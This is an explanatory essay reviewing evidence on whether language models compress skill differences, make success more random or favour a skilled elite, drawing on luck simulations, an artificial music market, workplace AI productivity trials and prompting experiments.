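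*Seeding for Success* (2025) matched software players of equal strength in tabletop games and varied how strong they were. The stronger the players, the more the game's built-in randomness, such as the order of the cards, affected the result of a single match. The pattern was weaker in some games than others. The experiment shows that more skill on all sides doesn't eliminate the role of chance, but it doesn't show what happens when a gap in skill narrows, because the players in each match were equally good.

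Luck can also matter more when more people compete. Frank simulated contests for his book *Success and Luck* in which each contestant got random scores for skill and luck, with skill counting for 98% of the total and luck for 2%. The most skilled person won 22% of the time with 1,000 contestants but only 6% of the time with 100,000, according to InvestmentNews' *Here's how much luck really plays a part in your wealth* (2016).

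Frank argues that many people in a large contest are close to the top in skill. The most skilled person can expect only average luck and is only slightly better than the next few dozen people, one of whom is likely to be lucky enough to win.

Ordinary people still have no chance in these contests, because luck worth 2% of the score can't make up for middling skill. Luck decides who wins among the extremely skilled, and Frank writes that winners are almost always talented and hardworking. More competition would therefore produce the random-success scenario only if the spread of skill also shrank.

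The skill-and-luck calculation can be extended to a contest with 1,000 contestants. With the "before" figures, the winner's skill is on average 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, a level about one person in 500 reaches. With the "after" figures, the average falls to about 1.4 standard deviations, which about one person in 14 reaches. Many more people then have a realistic chance of winning, though the typical winner is still clearly better than average.

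### How early luck grows

Random success can go with very unequal incomes. The spread of success halves in the table, but the table measures how well people do, not how much buyers pay for their work, which is the subject of Rosen's theory. If the top performer gets nearly the whole market, the reward is just as large even if that performer succeeded by luck. Adler (2005), in *Stardom and Talent*, disagrees with Rosen about whether stars need to be more talented. In Adler's account, people enjoy an artist more when they know the work well and can talk about it with others, so audiences gather around a few names even if many artists are equally good.

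The best-known experimental evidence comes from Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. About 20% of participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers split the rest at random into eight "worlds" of about 700 people, where they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, so the experiment in effect ran the same market eight times.

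In the first of two experiments, the site displayed the songs in random order. In the second, people in the eight worlds saw them ranked by popularity. Downloads by people who chose independently were used as a measure of each song's quality.

In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people choosing independently. They were also less predictable, because a song's market share varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second experiment, where the site ranked the songs. That comparison is less reliable than the others because 36% of participants were female in the first experiment and 74% in the second.

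Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets, which have advertising and critics as well as download counts. Attention was limited even on their site, where the median participant listened to just one of the 48 songs. But the songs were free and trying a bad one took only a few minutes, so someone choosing accounting software has more reason to look past popularity than those listeners did.

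In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd astray*, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity rankings shown in a similar market. Most of the songs they had falsely promoted or demoted kept moving in that direction, but the very best songs eventually recovered. So a false ranking can be enough to determine which ordinary songs succeed, though exceptional quality offers some protection.

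Catovic's model includes a rule that can produce both outcomes. The chance that the next user picks a product is proportional to

(current popularity)^α × (appeal of its quality)

where α measures how strongly people follow the crowd. Suppose one product's quality would bring it 10% more users than a rival if nobody could see what others chose. Solving for the point at which shares stop changing, it ends up with 21% more users when α is 0.5 and about 2.6 times as many when α is 0.9. Below 1, then, crowd-following magnifies a real difference in quality, as in Rosen's theory. Above 1, a product that gets far enough ahead early can stay there even if it is worse.

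Simulations that aim to show the same thing for whole careers are weaker evidence. Scientific American's *The Role of Luck in Life Success* reported on one, "Talent vs Luck", in which lucky events double a person's wealth and unlucky ones halve it. Wealth became very unequal even though talent differed only modestly, and the most talented people were rarely the richest. jbwhit objects in *A Critical Response* that this conclusion is built into the model. The objection is fair, since repeated doubling and halving will make any group very unequal, and the simulation can't show that real careers work this way.

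### Who can afford to keep trying

If success is random, language models let more people try for it, including those with little money and an ordinary idea. But the number of successes doesn't grow unless buyers' attention also grows.

Suppose 1,000 equally skilled people each launch one product a year and ten products become hits, so each person has a 1% chance of a hit. If everyone uses language models to launch ten products, there are 10,000 products but still ten hits, and each person can expect as many hits as before. Now suppose that 50 people have enough savings to launch 200 products each, while the others still launch ten. The 50 make 10,000 of the 19,500 products and can expect about half the hits. Each of them can expect a hit about every ten years, while each of the others can expect one about every 195 years, roughly half as often as before language models.

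Contestants can also choose how much to rely on luck. If only scores above 2 win a prize, someone who reliably scores about 1 will almost never win, but they have a 16% chance if they take gambles that average 1 with a standard deviation of 1. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) shows that when contestants take such risks, having more applicants for each place need not produce more deserving winners. Language models make many gambles easier to take, which could make rewards more random even where differences in skill stay the same.

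Repetition has the opposite effect, because luck evens out over many attempts, as the statistician Jeffrey Rosenthal notes in a University of Toronto article. In the "after" column of the table, luck explains 80% of the variance in a single attempt. If we compare people's averages over sixteen independent attempts each, the standard deviation of luck falls from 0.5 to 0.125, and luck's share of the variance falls back to 20%. Someone with a small but real advantage therefore benefits from making many attempts, and over a long career may look much like a member of a skilled elite.

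That calculation holds only if the attempts are independent, and in markets like the music site they often aren't. A first hit brings followers, who make a second hit more likely, so early luck becomes a lasting advantage instead of averaging out.

This makes it harder to use persistence to separate luck from skill. The 50 people with savings would have most of the hits year after year, and someone who was lucky once and kept the audience might also keep having hits. In either case, the same names would stay at the top of the data on solo founders' revenue. To tell these people from a skilled elite, researchers would also need to know how many products each person launched and how many customers they had before each launch.

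## Controlled experiments: who improves most with a language model

In a real market, differences in savings, followers and the number of attempts obscure the link between skill and success. A randomised trial removes most of these influences. Researchers give everyone the same kind of work, randomly choose who may use a language model, and compare the results. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference too large for chance must come from the model. If the researchers also measured each person's skill beforehand, they can see whether weak or strong workers gained more.

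### Where weaker workers gained most

Four studies supply most of the evidence for compression. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, tested ChatGPT on office writing in early 2023. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, followed customer support staff at a company that sells business software. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua led the study of Boston Consulting Group consultants that Mollick described in his newsletter. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three trials with programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a large company they do not name. The consultants' figures in the table are those that Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) give in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*

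| Work | People | Tool | Average effect | Weaker or newer workers | Stronger workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office writing | 453 | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 40% less time, 18% higher quality | 1 to 2 points better on a 7-point scale, and faster | Same quality, faster |
| Customer support | 5,172 | Suggested replies from a GPT-3 system | 15% more problems solved per hour | 30% more | Slightly faster, slightly lower quality |
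| Consulting | 758 | GPT-4 | 12% more tasks, done 25% faster | Quality up 43% | Quality up 17% |
| Programming | 4,867 | Assistant that suggests code | 26% more tasks completed | Larger gains | Smaller gains |

Noy and Zhang's experiment shows why a control group matters. Marketers, grant writers, managers and other professionals each did two tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as writing a press release or a delicate email. Everyone did the first without help, and half could use ChatGPT for the second. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the work without knowing who had used it. In the group without ChatGPT, the correlation between the two grades was 0.41. Someone who scored one standard deviation below average on the first task would therefore score, on average, only about 0.4 below on the second even without help, because a bad first grade is partly bad luck. Without a control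 group, a researcher would have attributed that improvement to ChatGPT. With ChatGPT the correlation was 0.14, so the tool removed roughly two-thirds of the difference that would otherwise have remained.

Most participants submitted ChatGPT's text with few changes, and a third reported submitting its first answer unedited. Those who edited worked for another 3.3 minutes on average, and the time they spent was unrelated to their grade. People who used ChatGPT scored no higher on average than raw ChatGPT output that Noy and Zhang mixed in with the submissions. In the terms of the two-worker model, ChatGPT did the whole job, and the gap shrank because nearly everyone submitted text that was mostly ChatGPT's.

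When submissions are so similar, their grades depend more on who grades them. Two people grading the same piece agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.44. If clients had been choosing between these press releases, much would have depended on which client read which one, and success would have looked largely random even though the narrower range of quality caused it.

Noy and Zhang expect smaller effects in real jobs. Their tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well because they fitted into a short prompt and needed no knowledge of a particular company. Two months after the experiment, 42% of those who had been given ChatGPT were using it at work, against 27% of the others. About a third of those not using it said it was no use in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

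Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied customer support agents serving real customers over a far longer period, but the agents did not get the assistant at random. The company introduced it to different agents at different times, so the researchers compared agents who already had it with agents who did not have it yet. That comparison is weaker than random assignment if the early users differed from the rest in ways that also affected their improvement.

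The system watched each conversation and proposed replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The gap seems to have closed because weaker agents began to write more like the best ones. With the tool, agents with two months' experience performed as well as unassisted agents with more than six. Some of the improvement came from learning, since agents still did better when software faults cut off the suggestions than they had before the tool arrived, especially those who had followed it most closely. The best agents also followed the suggestions more and more, although doing so slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that later versions of the system will have fewer original answers from top agents to learn from.

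The 26% gain in programming has a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the plausible range is about 6% to 46%, and results differed between companies. Cui and colleagues found that less experienced programmers were more likely to adopt the tool, so their larger gains partly reflect greater use.

*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a trial at the Chinese retailer Alibaba in which access to a language model improved average service among customer service staff with less than a year in the job. The fifth of staff with the lowest customer ratings beforehand had a usage rate of 39.3%, compared with 18.3% for the fifth with the highest. Even if the tool helped everyone equally each time they used it, giving all staff access would have helped the weakest about twice as much as the strongest. A trial can thus narrow the gap between weak and strong workers because the strong ones use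 the tool less, and the gap might widen again if a better model gave strong workers a reason to use it more.

### Where stronger workers gained most

A field experiment in Kenya, led by Nicholas Otis, is the most important exception, because it measured financial results. Small-business owners got AI advice on running their firms. As Cruces and colleagues summarise it, the advice had no significant average effect on revenue or profit, but owners who had been doing well before the experiment gained and those who had been doing badly lost. The owners' task was more open than that of the writers and call-centre staff. Someone who asks for ways to raise sales gets several plausible ideas, and has to decide which ones suit the shop, which ones it can afford, and how to carry them out.

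Debaters also have to make choices under pressure, and in Antonio Roldán-Monés's debating competition AI helped only the stronger ones. Agrawal and colleagues attribute their gain to better rhetoric and rebuttal and to greater credibility. Debaters, like sellers, also have to beat an opponent, whereas a grader can give every press release a six out of seven.

The two-worker model assumes that people use a tool only where it does better than they do. The losses among weaker Kenyan owners suggest that this assumption can fail, because people sometimes take advice that is worse than their own judgement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note the same problem among Dell'Acqua's consultants, whose performance GPT-4 could lower on tasks beyond its abilities. If strong workers are better at noticing when the model is wrong, an unreliable tool can widen the gap between strong and weak workers.

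Non-experimental evidence is also divided. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of more than 160,000 software developers, led by Simone Daniotti, that found productivity gains concentrated among experienced developers and little benefit for beginners. This conflicts with the programming trials in the table, but developers in the larger study chose whether to use AI, and experienced developers may use it for different tasks than beginners do.

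The study that seemed to offer the most striking evidence for a skilled elite turned out to be unusable. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted it in November 2024. It examined an AI tool for discovering materials at a US company. According to The Decoder, he claimed gains of 44% in new materials, 39% in patents and 17% in product innovations. According to a summary on Slashdot, the best of the 1,018 scientists gained by judging the AI's suggestions well, and the weakest gained very little. The European Central Bank and the US Congressional Research Service both cited the paper, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

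On 16 May 2025, MIT stated in *Assuring an accurate research record* that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. MIT did not publish the findings of its review, citing student privacy law, so outsiders don't know exactly what was wrong. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, whom the paper had acknowledged in a footnote, had raised concerns with MIT and asked people not to rely on the paper. A month after MIT's statement, the magazine *Finance & Development* removed the references to the paper from Agrawal and colleagues' article. Arguments from late 2024 and early 2025 that AI favours the best scientists may still depend on it.

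### A test across education levels

Most trials study people an employer has selected. Consultants at one firm have similar degrees and passed similar interviews, so a trial there cannot test whether AI narrows the gap between people with and without a degree. Cruces and colleagues therefore recruited 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 in Argentina, outside any firm, in late 2025. Of these, 654 had finished more than half of a course beyond high school, and 520 had finished less than half or had no education beyond high school.

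Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss at a cafeteria, a food delivery service or a home appliance shop. They had to read a report made up of a text, a chart and a table, work out what was going wrong, and reply with a diagnosis and a proposal. Good answers earned supermarket gift cards worth up to about $18. Just under half the participants, chosen at random, had an assistant in the same window and a short tutorial on using it. The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and already had the report.

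Content made up two-thirds of the score and writing one-third. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, graded each answer ten times, and the researchers averaged the results. A model might give higher grades to text that another model wrote, so two economics students also graded a tenth of the answers by hand, without knowing who had used AI or how much education each person had. The correlation between their grades and the model's was above 0.9.

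The table gives average scores in standard deviations, with the less educated group without AI set at zero. All participants answered the unaided questions right after the task, without the assistant.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Task score, less educated | 0 | 1.24 |
| Task score, more educated | 0.55 | 1.38 |
| Gap in task score | 0.55 | 0.14 |
| Found the cause of the problem, less educated | 50% | 84% |
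| Found the cause of the problem, more educated | 65% | 88% |
| Unaided questions afterwards, less educated | 0 | 0.17 |
| Unaided questions afterwards, more educated | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Gap on unaided questions | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The gap in task scores between more and less educated people fell from 0.548 standard deviations to 0.139 with AI, a reduction of about three-quarters. The 95% confidence interval for the remaining gap runs from about −0.03 to 0.31, so it could be zero or more than half the original gap. Access to the assistant also mattered more than education. Less educated people with the assistant scored more than twice as far above the zero point as more educated people without it.

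The effect probably didn't arise because the task was too easy, since only 13% of the less educated participants with AI, and 21% of the more educated, scored close to full marks. The researchers estimate that 13% of the control group cheated by using outside AI, which would make the measured effect too small. The gap narrowed on every measure except time. With AI, the more educated finished about 50 seconds sooner than the less educated, compared with 16 seconds without it, though chance could explain the change.

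In the experiment by Cruces and colleagues, AI narrowed the gap between education groups, but individual scores still varied widely. A rough calculation from the reported standard errors puts the standard deviation of all scores at about 1.10 without AI and 1.04 with it. Education accounted for about 6% of the variance without AI and less than 1% with it, so schooling barely predicted who would do well with the assistant.

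The chat logs help explain why the gap between the two education groups narrowed but did not close. Among the 471 people who used the assistant, both groups sent about the same number of messages, nearly three per person, and asked for help with about the same share of the task. About two-thirds simply asked the assistant to draft the reply. Less educated participants could therefore get most of the model's benefit without any special technique.

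More educated participants gave the assistant better directions. They were 6.7 percentage points more likely to open with a highly specific request and 7.5 points more likely to work through the problem in an organised sequence. They also gave more detailed guidance on how to reason about the problem. Less educated participants were 10 points more likely to paste the assistant's text into their answer whole, while more educated participants more often combined the text with their own writing.

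Together, measures of how people used the assistant account for about 49% of the variation in scores among those who used it. That may overstate the value of technique, because one of the measures is the share of the task for which someone asked for help, and a person who asks about one question out of three will get less help than someone who asks about all three. Cruces and colleagues treat these links as correlations only. The student experiment in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* also found that technique mattered.

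### Whether the gains last without the tool

An employer might reasonably credit the assistant if a weaker worker produces good work only while using it. Cruces and colleagues tested for this by having participants, without the assistant, explain the cause of the problem to the boss in their own words and answer two multiple-choice questions about the material.

Among less educated people, those who had used AI scored 0.17 standard deviations higher on the test than those who had not. Among the more educated, the gain was 0.07, which could be due to chance. The education gap on the test fell from 0.30 to 0.20, but that could also be due to chance. People took the test minutes after the task, and it covered the same material, so it measures what they learned from one problem and can't show that they became better at solving new ones.

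Scores on the unaided questions differed greatly depending on how people had used the assistant. Cruces and colleagues compared participants who had asked for help with much of the task but differed in how long they worked on it. Both groups did very well on the task, averaging 1.88 for those who spent longer and 1.97 for those who hurried, so a manager reading only the replies to the boss could not have told them apart. On the unaided questions, those who had spent longer scored 0.73 and those who had hurried scored 0.07. The participants chose how long to work, so the difference may partly reflect how conscientious they were.

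Other studies have followed people for longer, with mixed results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a knowledge test straight afterwards and still had an advantage a week later, though their essays were hardly any better. Cruces and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who had used AI did worse once they lost access to it, mainly because they had relied on it instead of thinking for themselves. Whether weaker workers keep any of their gain seems to depend less on the tool than on how they use it.

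### Experienced programmers and the problem of finding a control group

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the best-known trial in which AI slowed people down. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. When allowed to use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points.

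The trial included no weaker programmers for comparison, so it doesn't show by itself that language models narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers. But it fits the pattern in which the best workers have the least to gain, and it is another case of people using a tool where it didn't help them.

The 19% figure dates from the first half of 2025. METR (2026) reports on a larger trial that began in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten who had taken part before now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 newcomers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. METR calls these estimates unreliable and believes the true speed-up is probably larger.

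Programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to join the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to report how long any one task had taken.

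This seriously limits a trial's ability to detect a skilled elite. The people who gain most from AI have the most to lose if they are randomly assigned to work without it, so they are the most likely to stay out, and trials will miss more of them as the tools improve. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for large differences in the same data and estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 25% for the programmer who gained most. That is far short of a few people becoming many times more productive, but such people would have had good reason not to take part.

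Surveys reach people who avoid trials, but they have their own bias. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, academics and founders, how AI had changed their work. The median answers were that they worked three times as fast and produced 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Those who used AI more and had more experience with it reported larger gains, which fits the skilled-elite scenario. METR examined seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

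### Trials of newer models and agents

Most trials so far tested models from 2023 to 2025, and nearly all tested assistants rather than agents. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reviews the studies of writing, customer support, consulting and programming and notes that each examined a tool that completes code or holds a conversation. An agent changes what the person does. For example, a programmer using an agent describes the job, waits, and checks the result instead of writing code with suggestions.

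*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an early trial of that kind of work in customer service at Alibaba. For 17 days in August 2024, an AI agent handled suitable chats for some of 647 randomly selected workers, who supervised it and answered the remaining chats themselves. The trial covered about 680,000 chats. Agents have improved a great deal since then.

METR has tried a way around the shortage of people willing to join a control group. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant used AI and was randomly assigned either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its earlier Claude Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active work to speed up a program for adapting an AI model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot, and it compared two models, so it does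 not measure what AI adds to unaided work. The same design could also address inequality if researchers tested each person's skill first. They could then see whether the newer model helped weak or strong programmers more, a question that Benzell and Myers's model leaves open.

### From a better score to a higher income

Most trials measure only output on a task that the researchers chose. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on wages or hiring at the company. They point out that a firm whose novices improve might hire more novices or look for an AI system that replaces them. Either response could matter more to the novices than a 30% gain in problems solved.

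Pay also depends on the employer's rules. In Alibaba's agent trial, workers received the same credit for a suitable chat whether they answered it themselves or supervised the agent answering it, so those who got through more chats earned more. A lower rate for supervised chats would have left more of the gain with the company.

A business also has to sell what it makes, and of the experiments described here, only the Kenyan one measured what customers paid. It found no average gain and a wider gap between stronger and weaker businesses. It is also the experiment closest to a solo founder's situation, so it is some evidence against the idea that AI narrows the gap between founders. But it was a single trial with small firms and an older model, and it doesn't show that AI never helps weak businesses.

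The trials also don't show who would succeed repeatedly. Noy and Zhang's participants and those in Argentina did one task each with AI. A better test of the random-success scenario would give each person AI for ten tasks and check whether the same people kept performing best. That would cost more than a one-off trial, but it would need no unaided group, so it would avoid METR's problem with people refusing to work without AI.

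Trials also give everyone the tool, but outside trials not everyone uses it. The weakest staff in Alibaba's customer service team used AI most, but across the United States use is higher in richer households. *Who Benefits From AI?* (Bailey, 2026) cites Census figures in which 77% of adults in households earning $150,000 or more had used AI in the previous two months, against 42% in households earning under $25,000. In Argentina, having the assistant helped more than being better educated. If better-educated people are also the ones who use AI, they have both advantages, and a tool that narrows the gap in every trial could still widen it outside.

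## How much skill at using language models matters

The two-worker model assumes that a tool works equally well for everyone. In the skilled-elite scenario, a few people instead get many times more than others from the same language model. Experiments on prompting and records of ordinary work give some idea of how much users differ.

### A better prompt or a better model

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues measured how much of the benefit of a better model depends on the user. They studied image generators, which, like language models, people instruct through written prompts. In December 2023 they asked 1,893 people to copy a picture, such as a photo of a woman with a shopping basket, by describing it in prompts. Each person had 25 minutes to try at least ten prompts, and the best fifth earned a bonus worth twice the basic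 payment. The researchers randomly gave each person OpenAI's DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 first rewrote every prompt. Nobody knew which version they had. A program scored how closely each image matched the original.

People with DALL-E 3 came an average of 0.19 standard deviations closer to the original. They wrote prompts that were 24% longer, although nobody had told them to. To separate the model's effect from that of the prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran the prompts written for DALL-E 2 through DALL-E 3. This produced 51% of the improvement. The rest came from people adapting their prompts to what DALL-E 3 could do. When the researchers ran the prompts written for DALL-E 3 through DALL-E 2, the images were no better than those DALL-E 2's own users had made.

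In 2025 the team repeated the experiment with a task that has no single right answer. Another 1,857 people designed a logo for an imaginary organisation, such as a family-owned brewery in Vermont. GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, compared pairs of logos and chose the one that better met the brief. People with DALL-E 3 again wrote prompts about a quarter longer, but this time the extra length hardly mattered.

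| | Copying a picture | Designing a logo |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from using DALL-E 3 instead of DALL-E 2, in standard deviations | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Share of the gain due to the model | 51% | 93% |
| Share due to changed prompts | 48% | 7% (could be chance) |
| Effect of automatic rewriting on the gain | 58% smaller | 3% larger (could be chance) |
| Gain at the 90th percentile of results, relative to the 10th | 57% | 51% |

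Automatic rewriting did harm in the copying task because GPT-4 often added details or changed the meaning, which moved the image away from the original. Someone designing a logo has no original to match. The researchers also could not switch rewriting off completely. According to an earlier version of the paper by Jahani and colleagues, GPT-4 still altered 59% of prompts in the group that was supposed to have none altered, though more lightly. The 58% therefore compares heavy rewriting with light rewriting.

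In both tasks, the better model raised poor results by nearly twice as much as good ones (last row of the table, calculated from the paper's estimates). This comparison uses positions in the ranking of results and does not follow particular people, but it is evidence of compression. Jahani and colleagues also checked whether people with better results gained more from changing their prompts, as the skilled-elite scenario would predict, and found no measurable difference.

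David Holtz, one of the researchers, told MIT Sloan's *Study* that the best prompters in the copying task were people who could express ideas clearly in everyday language, not software engineers. If he is right, people who already write well start with an advantage in prompting.

It may also be hard to profit from better prompts when quality is a matter of taste. Jahani and colleagues asked people to judge about 19,000 pairs of logos, but the judges disagreed too much to give stable scores. A designer who writes excellent prompts can't charge much for the skill if clients don't agree on which logos are better.

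The experiments are a limited guide to this question because they show what ordinary people learn in 25 minutes, while a skilled elite would presumably have hundreds of hours of practice. The image generators also had no memory of earlier prompts, unlike a language model in a long conversation.

### Why a ceiling on quality matters

Jahani and colleagues explain the narrowing with a formula for the quality of a result:

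quality = 1 − e^(−θsx)

where θ is the capability of the model, s is the user's skill at prompting and x is the effort spent on prompts. Quality can approach 1 but never exceed it. If each unit of effort costs k, and people stop when more effort is no longer worth its cost, quality ends up at 1 − k/(θs).

Suppose k is 0.02, a skilled user has s = 1 and an unskilled one has s = 0.25. With a model of capability 0.25, the skilled user reaches 0.92 and the unskilled one 0.68. With a model of capability 1, they reach 0.98 and 0.92. The gap falls from 0.24 to 0.06 because the skilled user was already close to the ceiling.

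The ceiling is plausible for copying a picture or answering a customer, but a person can always complete more projects or sell more. If output were capability multiplied by skill, the same improvement in the model would make the gap between the two users four times as large. Jahani and colleagues call their formulas illustrative, and they also work out a version without a ceiling, in which skill and capability add instead of multiplying. Gaps narrow in that version too. Whether a better model widens gaps therefore depends on whether it multiplies what a skilled user can do, and a test of single tasks with a best possible answer can't settle that.

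### A skill that grades do not capture

The student experiment in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* lasted longer and found larger differences between users. In it, 179 students at Texas A&M University, mostly engineering undergraduates, spent at least three hours a day for three days learning how language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the others could use anything except language models. On an exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 56% on average and the others 48%.

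The paper defines "AI interaction competence" as skill at writing precise prompts, checking the answers and refining them over several rounds. Students with a lot of this skill gained far more from ChatGPT than students with little, some of whom gained nothing or did worse. Beginners in the subject could make especially large gains, but only if they were good at working with ChatGPT.

The paper is inconsistent about how it measured this skill. According to its description of the survey, students rated their own interaction competence, but according to the results section, the researchers inferred it from behaviour and never asked for a rating. If it was a self-rating, some of the new gap may reflect confidence or earlier experience with ChatGPT. Cruces and colleagues, who analysed chat logs in Argentina, also found that better scores were linked to how people directed the assistant.

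Modest help seems to narrow the gap between users. The researchers gave some of the beginners using ChatGPT a roadmap of which topics to study and in what order. Those students scored 45% on average, against 38% for beginners without one, and the standard deviation of their scores was 14 percentage points instead of 22. The roadmap helped students with low interaction competence most. These differences are only weakly significant, meaning that if the roadmap had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large 5% to 10% of the time. Requiring beginners to study for an extra hour a day made no difference.

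The paper recommends short training in prompting and checking, but its experiment included no such training, so it can't show that the training works. The roadmap told students what to ask about but taught them nothing about prompting. A software company could easily build that guidance into a product.

### The productivity cliff

Bisardi (2025), in *The LLM Productivity Cliff*, proposes that people gain little from language models until they change how they organise their work, and then gain a great deal. He calls the ability behind this change "architectural literacy", which means breaking a vague goal into pieces that a model can handle, linking the pieces into a workflow, connecting models to data and other tools, and checking the results systematically. He distinguishes it from prompting skill, which improves a single exchange, and from subject knowledge, which lets someone recognise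 a wrong answer.

| Level | How the person works | Suggested effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Surface use | Writes single prompts and copies the answers | −20% to +15% |
| Workflow integration | Links several steps, supplies context and revises | +15% to +35% |
| Architectural design | Redesigns the task around models, with automatic checks | +38% to +200% |

Bisardi expects the cliff to fall between the middle and top skill levels, on complex, open-ended work where the software gives little guidance. Customer support systems that suggest each reply provide much of the necessary structure, which would explain why beginners gained so much from them.

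Bisardi says that no study from 2026 directly verifies the hypothesis and that the ranges are illustrative. He also lists other possible explanations for the apparent threshold, including earlier expertise, differences in tasks, and more capable people choosing the more advanced way of working. His evidence for the top level includes one programmer with about 50 hours of AI experience in METR's first trial, and Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code. The share of a company's code written by AI does not measure how much more its programmers accomplish.

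There isn't much of a break between the ranges either. The middle one ends at 35% and the top one begins at 38%, so someone could move between them with only a small increase. An increase of 200% is a threefold gain, not the order-of-magnitude change the text refers to. A threefold gain would still be enough to make a few people much richer in the kind of market Rosen described.

Bisardi suggests testing the hypothesis by following people through repeated tasks and looking for a sudden change in their performance as their way of working changes. Nobody has yet published such a study, which would have to measure errors, checking and rework as well as speed.

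### Programmers at work

Records of real work cover far more people than experiments do, and over much longer periods. Daniotti and colleagues (*Who is using AI to code?*, 2026) examined more than 30 million contributions that 160,097 developers made to projects on GitHub between 2019 and 2024. They trained a program to detect whether a person or an AI wrote a function (a self-contained block of code). They estimate that by the end of 2024, AI wrote about 29% of new U.S. functions in Python, a widely used programming language.

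They then compared the output of the same American developers in different quarters. Going from no AI use to the 29% average was associated with 3.6% more contributions. The increase was 6.2% for senior developers, while early-career developers had no measurable gain. Lower AI use doesn't explain this gap, since the newest arrivals on GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, compared with 27% for the most experienced. AI use was also associated with trying more new combinations of software libraries, again almost only among senior developers.

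Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers are quicker to understand AI-written code and spot its mistakes. This fits the view that AI rewards people who can judge its output, but it fits poorly with the idea of an elite of skilled prompters, because the advantage went with years of programming. David Autor has raised a related worry, warning young professionals about an "illusion of competence", according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*.

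The measured gains are also small. If they grew in proportion to use, a senior developer who wrote everything with AI would contribute about a fifth more. The true effect is probably larger, because the program sometimes misclassifies code, which lowers the estimates. But developers may use AI more in quarters when they are busy anyway, which would raise the estimates. Contribution counts also don't measure how good or useful the code is.

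Daniotti and colleagues tested whether the gains appear only above a certain level of use and found little evidence that they do. This weakens the idea of a sharp threshold without ruling it out, because they measured how much AI code people used, while Bisardi's threshold concerns how people organise their work. Their data also end in 2024, before coding agents were widely used.

In a company study led by Leonardo Gambacorta, by contrast, junior programmers gained more than senior ones when their employer introduced an AI coding tool, according to Bisardi. He suggests that the company's review process and existing code gave juniors the structure that volunteers on GitHub have to supply themselves. This is a reasonable guess, and if it is right, the value of a worker's skill depends partly on the employer.

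### Economists and their assistants

Academic economists differ in experience and in how much help they can afford. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* reported on "Equalizing or Polarizing?", a paper by Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang. Jiang and Wang combined publication records from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, with signs of AI-assisted writing in the papers and a survey of 227 economists.

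A study of economists found only weak evidence that AI raised their average number of working papers. Greater exposure to AI was associated with a smaller gap in output between economists with research assistants and those without, but a larger gap between senior and junior economists. After ChatGPT's release, economists without assistants placed a higher proportion of their papers in leading journals.

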